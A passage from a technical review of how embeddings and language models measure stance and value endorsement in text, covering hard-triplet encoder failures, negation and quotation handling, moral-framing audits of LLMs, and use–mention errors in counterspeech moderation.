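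Accuracy on the hard triplets fell to 48.3% for sentence-T5-XL and 6.3% for BGE-large. Two other widely used encoders, e5-large-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 26.7% and 8.2%. BGE-large did much worse than guessing because it not only failed to detect stance but consistently chose the text with the most similar wording, which was wrong by design.

#### Splitting the margin

Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting each embedding into two perpendicular parts. One part, *S*, contains the directions that reflect stance on the topic. The other, *T*, contains everything else, such as style and wording. If *a* is the participant's text, *p* the preferred statement and *n* the other statement, and all have length 1, the difference between the two cosine similarities is

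cos(*a*, *p*) − cos(*a*, *n*) = *a*ₛ · (*p*ₛ − *n*ₛ) + *a*ₜ · (*p*ₜ − *n*ₜ)

The first term is the preference part of the margin and the second is the nuisance part. There are no cross terms because the parts are perpendicular. The encoder gets the triplet right when the sum is positive, and cosine similarity gives both terms the same weight.

In the example about religion, the margin was 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. If the preference part were +0.10, the nuisance part would be −0.15. The encoder's scores could therefore reflect the difference in stance and still rank the two statements wrongly.

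They also compare this margin with a model of what the participant actually prefers. They assume that people prefer statements close to their own position within *S*, so the utility of a statement *x* is −|*a*ₛ − *x*ₛ|². Expanding the square gives the difference in utility between the two statements:

2*a*ₛ · (*p*ₛ − *n*ₛ) + |*n*ₛ|² − |*p*ₛ|²

The first term is twice the preference part of the cosine margin. Cosine similarity leaves out the remaining terms, which depend on the lengths of the statements' embeddings within *S*. It also adds a nuisance part that has no counterpart in the participant's preferences.

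#### Why ordinary data hid the fault

People who share an opinion often share vocabulary, so the two parts of the margin tend to have the same sign on natural triplets, and an encoder that tracked only wording could still do better than chance. On the hard triplets the two parts have opposite signs, so the sign of the margin shows which part is larger.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal on natural data comes "almost entirely" from the nuisance part, which goes somewhat further than the test allows. Wording differs much more within the hard triplets than within most natural ones, so the nuisance part could dominate on the hard triplets while the preference part still contributed to accuracy on ordinary text. But the test shows that a good result on ordinary text isn't enough to establish that an encoder tracks stance.

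If two language models answer the same questions about family life, their answers will share a topic and probably much of their vocabulary. Differences in their cosine scores could then reflect phrasing, even if a validation study on other texts found that cosine similarity correlates with agreement.

### Retraining and projection

Blair and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to retrain the encoder on hard triplets. They collected 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions in two ways, one that took the opposing view in similar words and one that agreed in different words. They trained the encoder to place each original closer to the agreeing version than to the opposing one. Because the opposing version shares more of the original's wording, the encoder has to rely less on wording.

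They prove a version of this claim for a simplified scorer that multiplies the nuisance part by a weight λ, where λ = 1 gives ordinary cosine similarity. If the nuisance part favours the opponent on average for any given arrangement of the stance parts, then every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. This is because the loss for each triplet, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is convex in λ and its expected slope is already positive at λ = 0, so the expected loss keeps rising up to λ = 1. The theorem shows which way training should push the encoder, but doesn't guarantee how far it will move.

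If trained for too long, the encoder could instead learn a negative weight for the nuisance part and treat shared wording as evidence of disagreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL.

| Encoder | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
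| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The method worked well for two encoders, but the other two still chose the opponent in most hard triplets. The gains on natural data were small for all four. GPT-4o wrote both the training rewrites and the hard test triplets from the same prompt, so the encoder might have learned GPT-4o's rewriting habits. That probably isn't the main explanation, since training on rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same hard accuracy, 80.3%.

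Breaking the link between wording and stance in the training triplets was important. When Blair and colleagues trained sentence-T5-XL on triplets in which the ally shared the author's wording and the opponent didn't, hard accuracy rose only to 59.3%. Even the encoder trained with that link broken still made many errors because of similar wording. GPT-4o classified 913 of this encoder's errors on natural data, attributing 61% to surface similarity and another 20.5% to participants whose own texts gave too little indication of their views.

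An encoder described as "stance-aware" may not be reliable either. Ghafouri and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 to separate opposing opinions, producing StanceAware-SBERT. In the comparison by Blair and colleagues, its average accuracy on natural data was 58.5%, less than a percentage point above the original model's. It did much better than the original on Seattle's minimum wage (68.1% versus 54.4%) and much worse on personalising chatbots (36.4% versus 60.4%).

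The second repair keeps the encoder unchanged and learns from votes which parts of its embeddings to use. For each topic, Blair and colleagues fitted a linear projection that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, then ranked statements by their distance from the participant's text in this smaller space. The projection scored 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, despite being trained on no hard triplets. About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough for it to match the retrained encoder on natural triplets. Combining the two repairs raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%, while accuracy on natural triplets stayed about the same as with the projection alone, at 78.0%.

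The projection's success suggests that the original embeddings already contained information about stance, and that cosine similarity was a poor way to extract it. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, report a compatible result for models that weren't specifically trained for similarity. In two of these models, two different embeddings of the same sentence were nearly perpendicular, yet classifiers using either one did about equally well on many linguistic tasks. Nastase and Merlo argue that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, whereas cosine similarity treats every dimension alike.

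Both repairs would need more work before researchers could use them to score values. The projection requires votes or labels on the topic, which makes it a small trained model instead of a comparison with a description. Blair and colleagues mostly tested whether embeddings rank statements correctly for one participant. They don't establish that a given distance means the same thing across participants or topics, which researchers must assume when they average scores to compare two language models. The tests also used opinions on public issues, so accuracy could differ for descriptions of abstract values such as conformity.

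### Embedding axes against a judge

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tests anchor axes on real conversations. In the study, 403 American adults debated GPT-4o for three rounds, either on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or on whether social media makes people stupid. The model always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants reported their agreement with the statement before and after the debate.

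Liu and colleagues scored all 1,209 participant messages in three ways. GPT-5.5 rated each message's agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 without seeing the rest of the conversation. The researchers also placed each message on an axis from a statement of one position to a statement of the other, once with StanceAware-SBERT and once with an OpenAI encoder.

To check the axes, they used messages whose stance they largely knew. GPT-4o's messages argued for one side, while most participants' first messages argued for the other. The two groups' average scores were 1.42 standard deviations (*d*) apart on social media but only 0.37 apart on surveillance. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a random GPT-4o message would score closer to GPT-4o's side than a random participant message about 84% of the time on social media and 60% on surveillance. These figures may overstate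 how well the axes measure stance, because the two groups also differed in writing style.

An axis that works for one topic may not work for another, even with the same encoder. Researchers also can't compare raw scores across topics, because a two-point movement may represent very different changes of opinion on a strong axis and a weak one. Liu and colleagues therefore standardised the embedding scores within each topic.

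The three measures partly agreed. Across messages, the judge's ratings correlated 0.55 with the StanceAware-SBERT scores and 0.65 with the OpenAI scores. The two embedding scores correlated 0.73 with each other, but some of that agreement could come from errors they share.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, which was whether the measures could identify which people had changed their minds. For each participant, they subtracted the score of the first message from that of the third and compared the result with the change in self-reported agreement. The judge's measure had a modest but statistically significant correlation with self-reported change, while the embedding measure did not.

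The study measured each change by how far it moved towards the position GPT-4o was defending. Without this step, the correlations would have been much higher, because GPT-4o pushed supporters towards disagreement and opponents towards agreement. A measure that captured only the general direction of each group's movement would then have correlated with self-reported change, even if it couldn't tell persuaded participants from unpersuaded ones.

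The axes were more useful for group averages. All three measures showed participants moving towards GPT-4o's position over the debate, and more slowly on surveillance than on social media. A weak axis could by itself make movement look slower, so the judge's ratings are better evidence that the difference between the topics was real.

### Recovering Schwartz's circle

Embeddings can nevertheless reproduce a good deal of the psychology of values. The questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values has 57 items, each describing a person. Respondents say how similar they are to that person, and researchers use the correlations between their answers to test whether the values form Schwartz's circle. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, embedded the items to see whether their text alone would produce the same structure.

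Raw embeddings didn't capture the oppositions between values in the circle, because all the items share features of language that make their embeddings similar. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding. This removes much of what the texts have in common, as using two anchors on an axis does. Negative correlations between values then appeared.

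They then compared the correlations between values in the embeddings with those in human data from 49 countries. Across the 171 pairs of values, the two sets had a correlation of 0.74, so a linear model explained 55% of the variation. On a two-dimensional map, the values formed the expected circle, with self-direction roughly opposite conformity.

This is good evidence that embeddings contain information about how values relate to each other, which can help with designing questionnaires or finding overlaps between them. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes work by Wulff and Mata, who compared the items and labels of 459 psychological scales to find ones that measure the same thing under different names. The results were plausible, but the cutoff for calling two scales the same was largely arbitrary.

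Recovering the circle does not show that embeddings can measure endorsement. Pellert and colleagues embedded only questionnaire items, so they did not test whether embeddings can detect an author's support for or opposition to a value. The opposition they recovered is between two values, such as conformity and self-direction. Detecting an author's stance requires distinguishing support for conformity from opposition to conformity, and texts expressing these two stances can have very similar embeddings.

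Recovering the circle doesn't show that an encoder registers stance. Suppose one encoder registers stance perfectly, giving every item's denial exactly the opposite embedding, so that "It is important to her to obey" is *x* and "It is not important to her to obey" is −*x*. Replacing all 57 items with their denials would leave every similarity between items unchanged, because (−*x*) · (−*y*) = *x* · *y*. Now suppose a second encoder ignores stance and gives each item and its denial the same embedding. The replacement would again change nothing, and this encoder could recover the same circle from the original items as the first.

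Reversing a person's answer to a questionnaire item is simple arithmetic, but Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what reversing an embedding would mean.

Lin showed, using clinical symptoms instead of values, that a method can reproduce the correlations between questionnaire items without that being evidence that it measures individuals. He scored interviews with 189 people against 25 items on depression and trauma, then compared the correlations between items in these scores with those in the participants' own answers. With a model that detects support and contradiction, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.33. When Lin assigned each set of answers to the wrong participant, the result was still exactly 0.33, because reordering people doesn't change the correlations between items.

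Scores for individuals did depend on the correct pairing. The same model's depression scores correlated 0.54 with participants' own totals, but the correlation fell to around zero after the shuffle. Cosine similarity scores correlated only 0.15 and 0.26 with those totals, depending on the encoder. In a second sample of 86 people, the cosine correlations were higher, at 0.39 and 0.53, compared with 0.57 for the model that detects contradiction. Topic probably accounted for part of the cosine correlations, because they fell to 0.12 and 0.40 after Lin adjusted for how long people spoke and how much they talked about the symptoms.

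## Negation, quotation and reported speech

As the six sentences about obedience showed, adding "not" can reverse an author's position, and attributing a claim to someone else can leave the author's position open, even when the value words stay the same. Word counts miss both changes, and embeddings reflect them only weakly. Language models do better, but how much better depends on the model and on whether it is answering a question itself or labelling someone else's text.

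### Same value words, different commitments

Every sentence in the table contains "obey" or "obedience".

| Construction | Example | Author's stance on obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Plain negation | Children should not obey their parents | Opposition |
| Negative verb | We reject the idea that children should obey | Opposition |
| "Not only" | Children should not only obey but also be grateful | Support |
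| Double negation | No child should refuse to obey | Support |
| Conditional | If children must obey, parents must explain | Not stated |
| Reported speech | The minister claims that children should obey | Not stated |
| Quotation marks | What the school calls "obedience" is fear | Probably opposition |
| Irony | Of course children should obey, since adults are never wrong | Opposition, if ironic |

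A negation applies to only part of a sentence, which linguists call its scope. In "Children should not only obey", the "not" applies to "only", so the author still wants children to obey. Sometimes the scope is ambiguous. Someone who writes "Children should not obey because they fear punishment" may oppose obedience or may want children to obey for a better reason. A lexicon with a negation window would count the sentence as opposing obedience in either case.

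"Reject", "deny" and "refuse" have a negation built into their meaning, so a program that searches for "not" will miss it. They reveal the author's stance only if the author is the one rejecting, denying or refusing. Someone who writes "We reject obedience" opposes obedience, but someone who writes "The rebels reject obedience" could support either side.

In reported speech, the choice of verb can show whether the author shares the reported view. "The minister claims that children should obey" leaves the author's view open and perhaps hints at doubt. "The minister recognises that children should obey" commits the author to the claim as well. The author is still committed to it in "The minister does not recognise that children should obey", even though that sentence contains a "not" and reports somebody else's view. Sometimes nothing in the text marks whose view it states, as when a model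 writes a speech on a user's instructions.

A conditional can support a value or reject it. "If children obey, they stay safe" gives a reason to obey, whereas "If obedience were a virtue, we would admire every tyrant's army" implies that obedience isn't a virtue. Irony is harder to classify, because a sincere author could write the same words. To recognize it, the reader has to know something about the author or notice that the stated reason is absurd.

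### How close negated sentences are in embeddings

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how far negating a sentence moves its embedding. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and used a program to generate a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then checked whether an encoder placed the first sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

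In one pair, people rated the similarity of the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine encoders placed the first headline closer to its negation than to the second headline, and the ninth gave both a similarity of 0.95.

Across the whole dataset, the result depended on how similar the partner was. When people had rated a pair below 0.2, the negation was closer than the partner in 99% of cases, which may be reasonable for a measure of topic, since the partner was about something else. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases, so adding "not" moved a sentence about as far as rewriting it with some details changed. The partner was usually closer only for pairs rated above 0.8, in 77% of cases.

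In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in sentences written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report the angle between embeddings, where a smaller angle means greater similarity. In six of seven models, a sentence was closer on average to its negation than to its paraphrases. For Llama 3, the angles were 21.8 and 27.2 degrees (cosines of about 0.93 and 0.89). Replacing a word with its antonym moved the embedding even less, by 17.0 degrees. Antonyms matter here because "defy your parents" reverses "obey your parents" without any negation.

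#### Shared wording again

People usually negate a sentence by adding a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. Comparing a sentence's similarity to its negation with its similarity to its paraphrase therefore doesn't show whether an encoder ignores negation or is just very sensitive to wording.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two explanations. Frias measured shared wording by dividing the number of words two texts have in common by the number of distinct words across the two. Natural reversals of an instruction scored about 0.72 on this measure, and full restatements about 0.06. With pairs like these, the encoders' AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal was closer to the original than every restatement was.

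Frias then built a balanced set in which agreeing and opposing texts came in both similar and different wording. On this set, the same encoders had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.82. When reversals shared as many words with the original as paraphrases did, the two strongest encoders separated them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Some embeddings therefore do represent negation, but differences in wording usually outweigh it, as they did in the hard triplets of Blair and colleagues. The balanced set had only ten pairs of each kind per task, labelled by one person, so the individual figures are imprecise.

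*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) offers more direct evidence that encoders represent negation, even though similarity scores reflect it poorly. It examines models that embed images and text together, and subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The differences for different concepts pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.62.

Identifying what a negation applies to seems to be harder. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tests models that match descriptions to sounds, including descriptions that ask for one sound and exclude another. In CLAP, two descriptions with the requested and excluded sounds swapped had a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 when the sounds were replaced with different ones. In a larger model, WAVE-7B, the similarity after swapping was 0.90. If value statements behave the same way, "Obey your parents, not your friends" and "Obey your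 friends, not your parents" would have very similar embeddings.

People use similarity scores where a negation matters. Frias examined a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The program flagged none of 56 changes of meaning. One of them changed an instruction from withholding a study drug to administering it, and the cosine was 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" was even harder to detect than negation. A measure of how strongly a text endorses obedience would need to detect that weakening too.

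### Reweighting an embedding's dimensions

Cao also proposes a fix that leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in its embeddings that are sensitive to negation. The method starts from sets of three texts: a sentence *t*, a paraphrase *p* and a negated version *n*.

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the embedding. The contribution of dimension *k* to telling the paraphrase from the negation is

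*v*ₖ = *t*ₖ*p*ₖ / (|*t*| × |*p*|) − *t*ₖ*n*ₖ / (|*t*| × |*n*|)

If *v*ₖ is positive, that dimension pulls the sentence towards its paraphrase and away from its negation. Cao averages *v*ₖ over the training examples and divides by the largest average, so the most useful dimension scores 1. Calling the result *m*ₖ, the weight of the dimension is

*w*ₖ = exp(*a* × *m*ₖ) / [exp(*a* × *m*₁) + exp(*a* × *m*₂) + …]

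The constant *a* sets how strongly the weights differ. At *a* = 0 they are all equal and the cosine is unchanged. At *a* = 2, a dimension with *m* = 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with *m* = 0. The weights multiply both embeddings before the cosine is computed, so that dimension's product counts about 55 times as much.

The table gives average results for eight recent general-purpose encoders. In the simple test, the encoder had to choose between a paraphrase and a negated sentence. The harder test had three options that mixed negations with antonyms, so the encoder had to recognise, for example, that "not obedient" is close to "disobedient".

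| Test | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | 50% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| Negation with antonyms, weights learned from simple negation | 33% | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| Negation with antonyms, weights learned from 200 similar items | 33% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings | – | 0.866 | 0.857 |

The method lowered correlation with human ratings by only about one point, and a researcher can keep the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic. Two hundred examples were nearly enough, since a thousand raised accuracy on the harder test only to 75.2%. The method also improved gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, an encoder that was already good at negation, from 81.8% to 87.4%.

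The poor transfer is more of a concern. Weights learned from simple negation added only 2.4 points on the harder test, compared with 14.5 for weights learned from similar items, so weights fitted to sentences with "not" can't be expected to work on "defy" or "refuse". Frias also found poor transfer with a different repair, which adjusted the similarity score for shared wording. After Frias fitted it on the balanced set, its accuracy averaged over the two classes (chance was 50%) was 75% on one other collection of rewritten instructions and 53% on another, which came from a separate writing session.

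Retraining the encoder is the main alternative. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. It reports large gains on negation tests and comparable performance on general tests.

Neither repair turns similarity into a signed score. Cao's weights are all positive, so they change how much each dimension counts but don't indicate which texts support a value and which oppose it. The repairs may not affect quotations at all, because a sentence such as "The minister said that children should obey" contains no negation to detect.

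### Asking models what people should and should not do

A language model can answer a question about a sentence instead of just comparing it with another. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether models give the same moral verdict when a proposal changes from "They should" to "They should not".

They wrote 14 dilemmas covering medicine, finance, business, law, the military, education and science. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt described the case, stated a proposal and required the model to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving a one-sentence reason. Each dilemma had four proposals:

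- They should do the action.
- They should not do the action.
- They should pursue the goal even if it means they must do the action.
- They should not pursue the goal if it means they must do the action.

The first two differ only in the word "not". The other two also mention the goal and a condition, so Elkins and Chun don't attribute the effects of those two to negation alone. Sixteen models answered each proposal 30 times, for a total of 26,880 answers before unusable ones were removed.

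#### The Negation Sensitivity Index

To compare the proposals, Elkins and Chun convert each answer into apparent endorsement of the action. Let *d* be 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". The converted answer *a* is

*a* = *d* for an affirmative proposal, and *a* = 1 − *d* for a negated one

Agreeing that he should rob the store and disagreeing that he should not rob it therefore both count as 1. If *P*(*f*) is the share of answers with *a* = 1 under framing *f*, the Negation Sensitivity Index is

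NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

The score is 0 if apparent endorsement is the same under every framing, and 1 if it ranges from never under one framing to always under another. It measures sensitivity to "not" when calculated over the first two proposals, and sensitivity to framing in general when calculated over all four.

| Proposal | 4 small open models | 8 US commercial models | 4 Chinese models |
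|---|---|---|---|
| Should do the action | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do the action | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Goal, even if action | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Not goal, if action | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small open models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini) agreed 24% of the time that someone "should" do something, such as commit robbery, and 23% of the time that they "should not". On average, then, adding "not" made almost no difference to how often the models agreed. But disagreeing with "should not" was counted as endorsing the action, so apparent endorsement rose from 24% to 77%. This rise is easily misread as the models favoring an action more when it is forbidden.

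If *p* is the rate of agreement with "should" and *q* the rate of agreement with "should not", apparent endorsement is *p* with the first wording and 1 − *q* with the second. The index for this pair is therefore |*p* + *q* − 1|. A model that always takes the same side has *p* + *q* = 1. Elkins and Chun keep the sign, because a negative value means that a model tends to reject both proposals and a positive value means that it tends to accept both. The signed value was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

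Averages can hide differences between dilemmas. Elkins and Chun describe a soldier who has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models' apparent endorsement of firing was 100% with both "should" and "should not", which Elkins and Chun take as a sign that the models ignored the negation. Under the paper's scoring, however, this result means that the models always agreed he should fire and always disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. A model that ignored "not" would have scored 100% with "should" and 0% with "should not".

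The robbery case is a better example of instability. Apparent endorsement by US commercial models rose from 40% with "should rob" to 98% with "should not rob". Yet the same models always agreed that the man should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. Those answers are hard to reconcile under any view of robbery.

#### Individual and newer models

Over all four framings, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest index, at 0.86. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, had 0.71, higher than one of the small open models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 0.18. Sampling noise makes the range of four estimated percentages greater than zero even for a perfectly stable model, so Elkins and Chun subtracted the range expected from noise alone. This lowered Gemini 3 Flash's index to 0.07.

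Grok 4.1 had an index of 0.47 without its reasoning mode and 0.20 with it. This suggests that deliberation helps, although the evidence comes from one pair of models. Randomness in the answers doesn't explain the instability, because the index didn't fall when seven of the models answered with the randomness setting at zero.

The newest models from the three largest US developers in the audit were GPT-5.2, the Claude 4.5 models and Gemini 3 Flash. The audit did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The models it tested differ too much from one another to assume that the newer ones behave like any particular older one.

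### Why rejecting a prohibition is not endorsement

"Children should address their father as sir" and "Children should not address their father as sir" are contraries, which means they can't both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks it is up to the family would reject both. With contradictories, exactly one must be true. The contradictory of the first statement is "It is not the case that children should address their father as sir", which leaves open that they may.

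A person who regards an action as optional disagrees with both the "should" and the "should not" proposal. The conversion turns those answers into 0% endorsement under "should" and 100% under "should not", so a coherent view gets the maximum index of 1. Elkins and Chun recognise this and describe their measure as an upper bound on endorsement. Their companion audit of 23 models, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), uses the same formula under another name. However, it treats agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" as logically equivalent.

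To find out how much this mattered, two trained people read 198 of the answers, including the reasons, and decided whether each one supported the action, opposed it, called it permissible but not required, was uncertain or refused to judge. The agree/disagree measure had counted 102 of these answers as endorsement. The human labels confirmed only 63 of them. The other 39, or 38%, consisted of:

- 25 answers whose reasons opposed the action
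- 8 that were uncertain or said it depended
- 5 that refused to judge
- 1 that called the action permissible but not required

The 38% is the share of apparent endorsements that were false. In the whole sample, the measure counted 102 endorsements and people counted 64, so the measure's total was 59% too high. Neither percentage applies directly to all 26,880 answers, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include a higher proportion of negated proposals than the full data. None of the nine apparent endorsements from plain "should" proposals was false, compared with 26 of the 57 from the fourth, compound proposal.

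Only one answer called the action permissible, so the difference between rejecting a prohibition and endorsing the act explains very little of the overcount. Most of it came from self-contradictory answers, in which a model chose "disagree" for "They should not do it" and then explained why doing it would be wrong. Across the sample, the reasons conflicted with the decision in 13% of answers, and in 32% of those from the small open models. Having to choose before explaining may have contributed, since a model could not go back and change its first word.

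The human labels change the main result considerably. If each model counts equally, apparent endorsement rises from about 28% with "should" to about 42% with "should not". After Elkins and Chun adjusted the human labels for the makeup of the sample, actual endorsement fell from 34% to 26%. The sample is small, so even the direction of that change is uncertain, but the labels don't support the idea that forbidding an action made models favour it. The results still show that small models often gave the same answer whether or not the proposal contained "not".

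*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) already makes the stronger claim, summarising the audit as showing that open-source models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time. This treats disagreement with a prohibition as support for the action, an inference that the human coding undermined.

### Answering a negated question and reading a negated text

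A language model can mishandle negation as the subject of a study, by answering a negated question wrongly, or as the judge, by mislabeling a text that contains a negation. These errors need different remedies. If a model disagrees with both "Children should obey" and "Children should not obey", its answers are unreliable, and even a perfect judge can only record them as given. If the judge misreads a clear answer, the error is in the judging rather than in the model being scored.

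Elkins and Chun also tested judges, asking GPT-4o mini to sort the same 198 answers into the five human categories. It matched the human label 81% of the time, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 for both support and opposition. But it got none of the answers in the other three categories right, so its F1 score for each of those was zero. Its average F1 score across the five categories was therefore 0.35, half the minimum of 0.70 that Elkins and Chun had set. A newer judge, GPT-5 mini, sorted every answer into support or opposition.

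The judges could reach high accuracy because only 24 of the 198 answers belonged in those three categories. The same habit would cause more errors in a set of texts with more neutral discussion. These judges could usually tell which side a text took, but they were bad at noticing when it took neither. A measure of endorsement depends equally on both abilities.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model failed to understand the question. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of open models, mainly Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It found components that processed the negation correctly, but also attention in later layers that pushed the answer towards a simple shortcut. Disabling those later components greatly improved accuracy on questions with negations. The models had the relevant information but didn't use it in their answers,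 much like the encoders in *Similarity Is Not Logic*.

The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy for negation with a prefix and negation with "not", even though the content is the same. A test that uses only "not obedient" may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles "disobedient".

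The best models can largely handle negation in formal problems. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, turned small logic programs into English and told models which of four formal meanings of "not" to use. Logicians need more than one because, for example, some databases treat an unlisted fact as false, while other systems treat it as unknown. Two frontier models got every answer right on the main test set. The best open model got between 59% and 74%, depending on the meaning. Reordering the rules also changed the open models' answers in more than half of the cases where the order shouldn't matter.

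A model that can solve these puzzles should have little trouble with the plain "not" in "Children should not obey". But each puzzle specifies what "not" means and has one correct answer, so the puzzles don't test whether a model can detect when an author is hedging, quoting or declining to take a side.

### Counterspeech and the use–mention distinction

The best evidence on quotation comes from research on online abuse. People who write counterspeech, meaning replies to harmful speech, often repeat the words they object to. A filter that can't distinguish using those words from mentioning them will remove the reply along with the abuse. Scoring a criticism of obedience as endorsement is the same mistake, with less serious consequences.

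Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* with 1,826 pairs of statements. One statement in each pair contained hate speech or misinformation, and the other replied to it. In one pair, the first writer calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats the phrase to say it is inaccurate. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

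Models had to decide whether a text used the harmful language or only mentioned it, and, as a separate task, whether the text was itself hateful or misinformative. The replies were all harmless, but GPT-4, the best model in the study, made the following errors on them.

| Question put to GPT-4 | Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text use the language or mention it? | 20.0% | 23.4% |
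| Is the text hateful or misinformative? | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| The same, after teaching the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |

GPT-4 often recognised a reply as harmless even when it misjudged whether the reply used or mentioned the language. But it was more likely to flag a reply as harmful when it had mistaken mention for use (15.8%) than when it had correctly identified mention (4.5%). Some of this difference could reflect difficult texts that cause every kind of error.

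Older and simpler systems did worse. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic. A classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation, so it was probably responding almost entirely to the topic.

To teach the distinction, Gligorić and colleagues put a definition of use and mention in the prompt, told the model that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, added worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Wrongly flagged replies fell by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation. But GPT-4 also caught slightly fewer harmful statements, with detection falling from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. The worked examples alone produced more than half of the improvement for hate speech and most of it for misinformation. Adding examples of quoted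 and criticised values is probably an easy way to improve the instructions for a judge of values.

GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks signal that the words belong to somebody else. For hate speech, the figures were 28.6% and 7.2%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that exact quotations contain more severe language. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 replies to misinformation and seven to hate speech had quotation marks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

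The tone of a reply mattered too. Models made fewer mistakes when a reply used strong words such as "fake" or "lying", and more when it mentioned vaccines or gene therapy and corrected the claim politely. If this carries over to values, a judge would be more likely to misclassify mild criticism of obedience, which is the kind language models tend to write, than angry criticism.

#### Tests from 2026

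These error rates are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and there is little evidence on their successors. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents 163 minimal pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, about misogyny. In 72 of them, both sentences contain the same slur, but one condemns it. A rule that flags every slur labels exactly half of these sentences correctly but gets no pair right, because a pair counts only if both labels are correct.

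The best of five simple trained classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. An unnamed frontier model labelled all of these pairs and the full set of 416 sentences correctly. That result is weaker than it looks, because the model had helped write the test and the sentences came from 40 templates. Yadav and Bhardwaj describe it as an optimistic ceiling. They also released a program for testing other models independently, but had not run it.

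Their main example exposes a problem with the labels. The sentence they label misogynistic translates as "She was called" followed by the slur, and its counterpart says that it is wrong to call a woman by that slur. The first sentence only reports what somebody said. A moderator might reasonably flag it, but a measure of the author's values should score it zero. The frontier model marked two templates as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. A perfect score on these pairs would therefore show that a model can recognise condemnation, but not that it can tell a neutral report from an endorsement.

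The test also leaves out sarcasm, irony and reclaimed slurs. Elkins and Chun tested only explicit negation, not rhetorical negation or verbs such as "refused". A model that passes every test in these two studies could still read the sarcastic sentence "Of course children should obey, since adults are never wrong" as sincere.

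## Stance detection and the choice of target

A stance detection program receives a text and a target, such as obedience, and labels the text as favour, against or neither. Because the labels show whether a text supports or opposes the target, stance detection is the most obvious way to separate endorsement from discussion. How well it works depends on which target the researcher names and whether the program uses that target.

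### Salience and position

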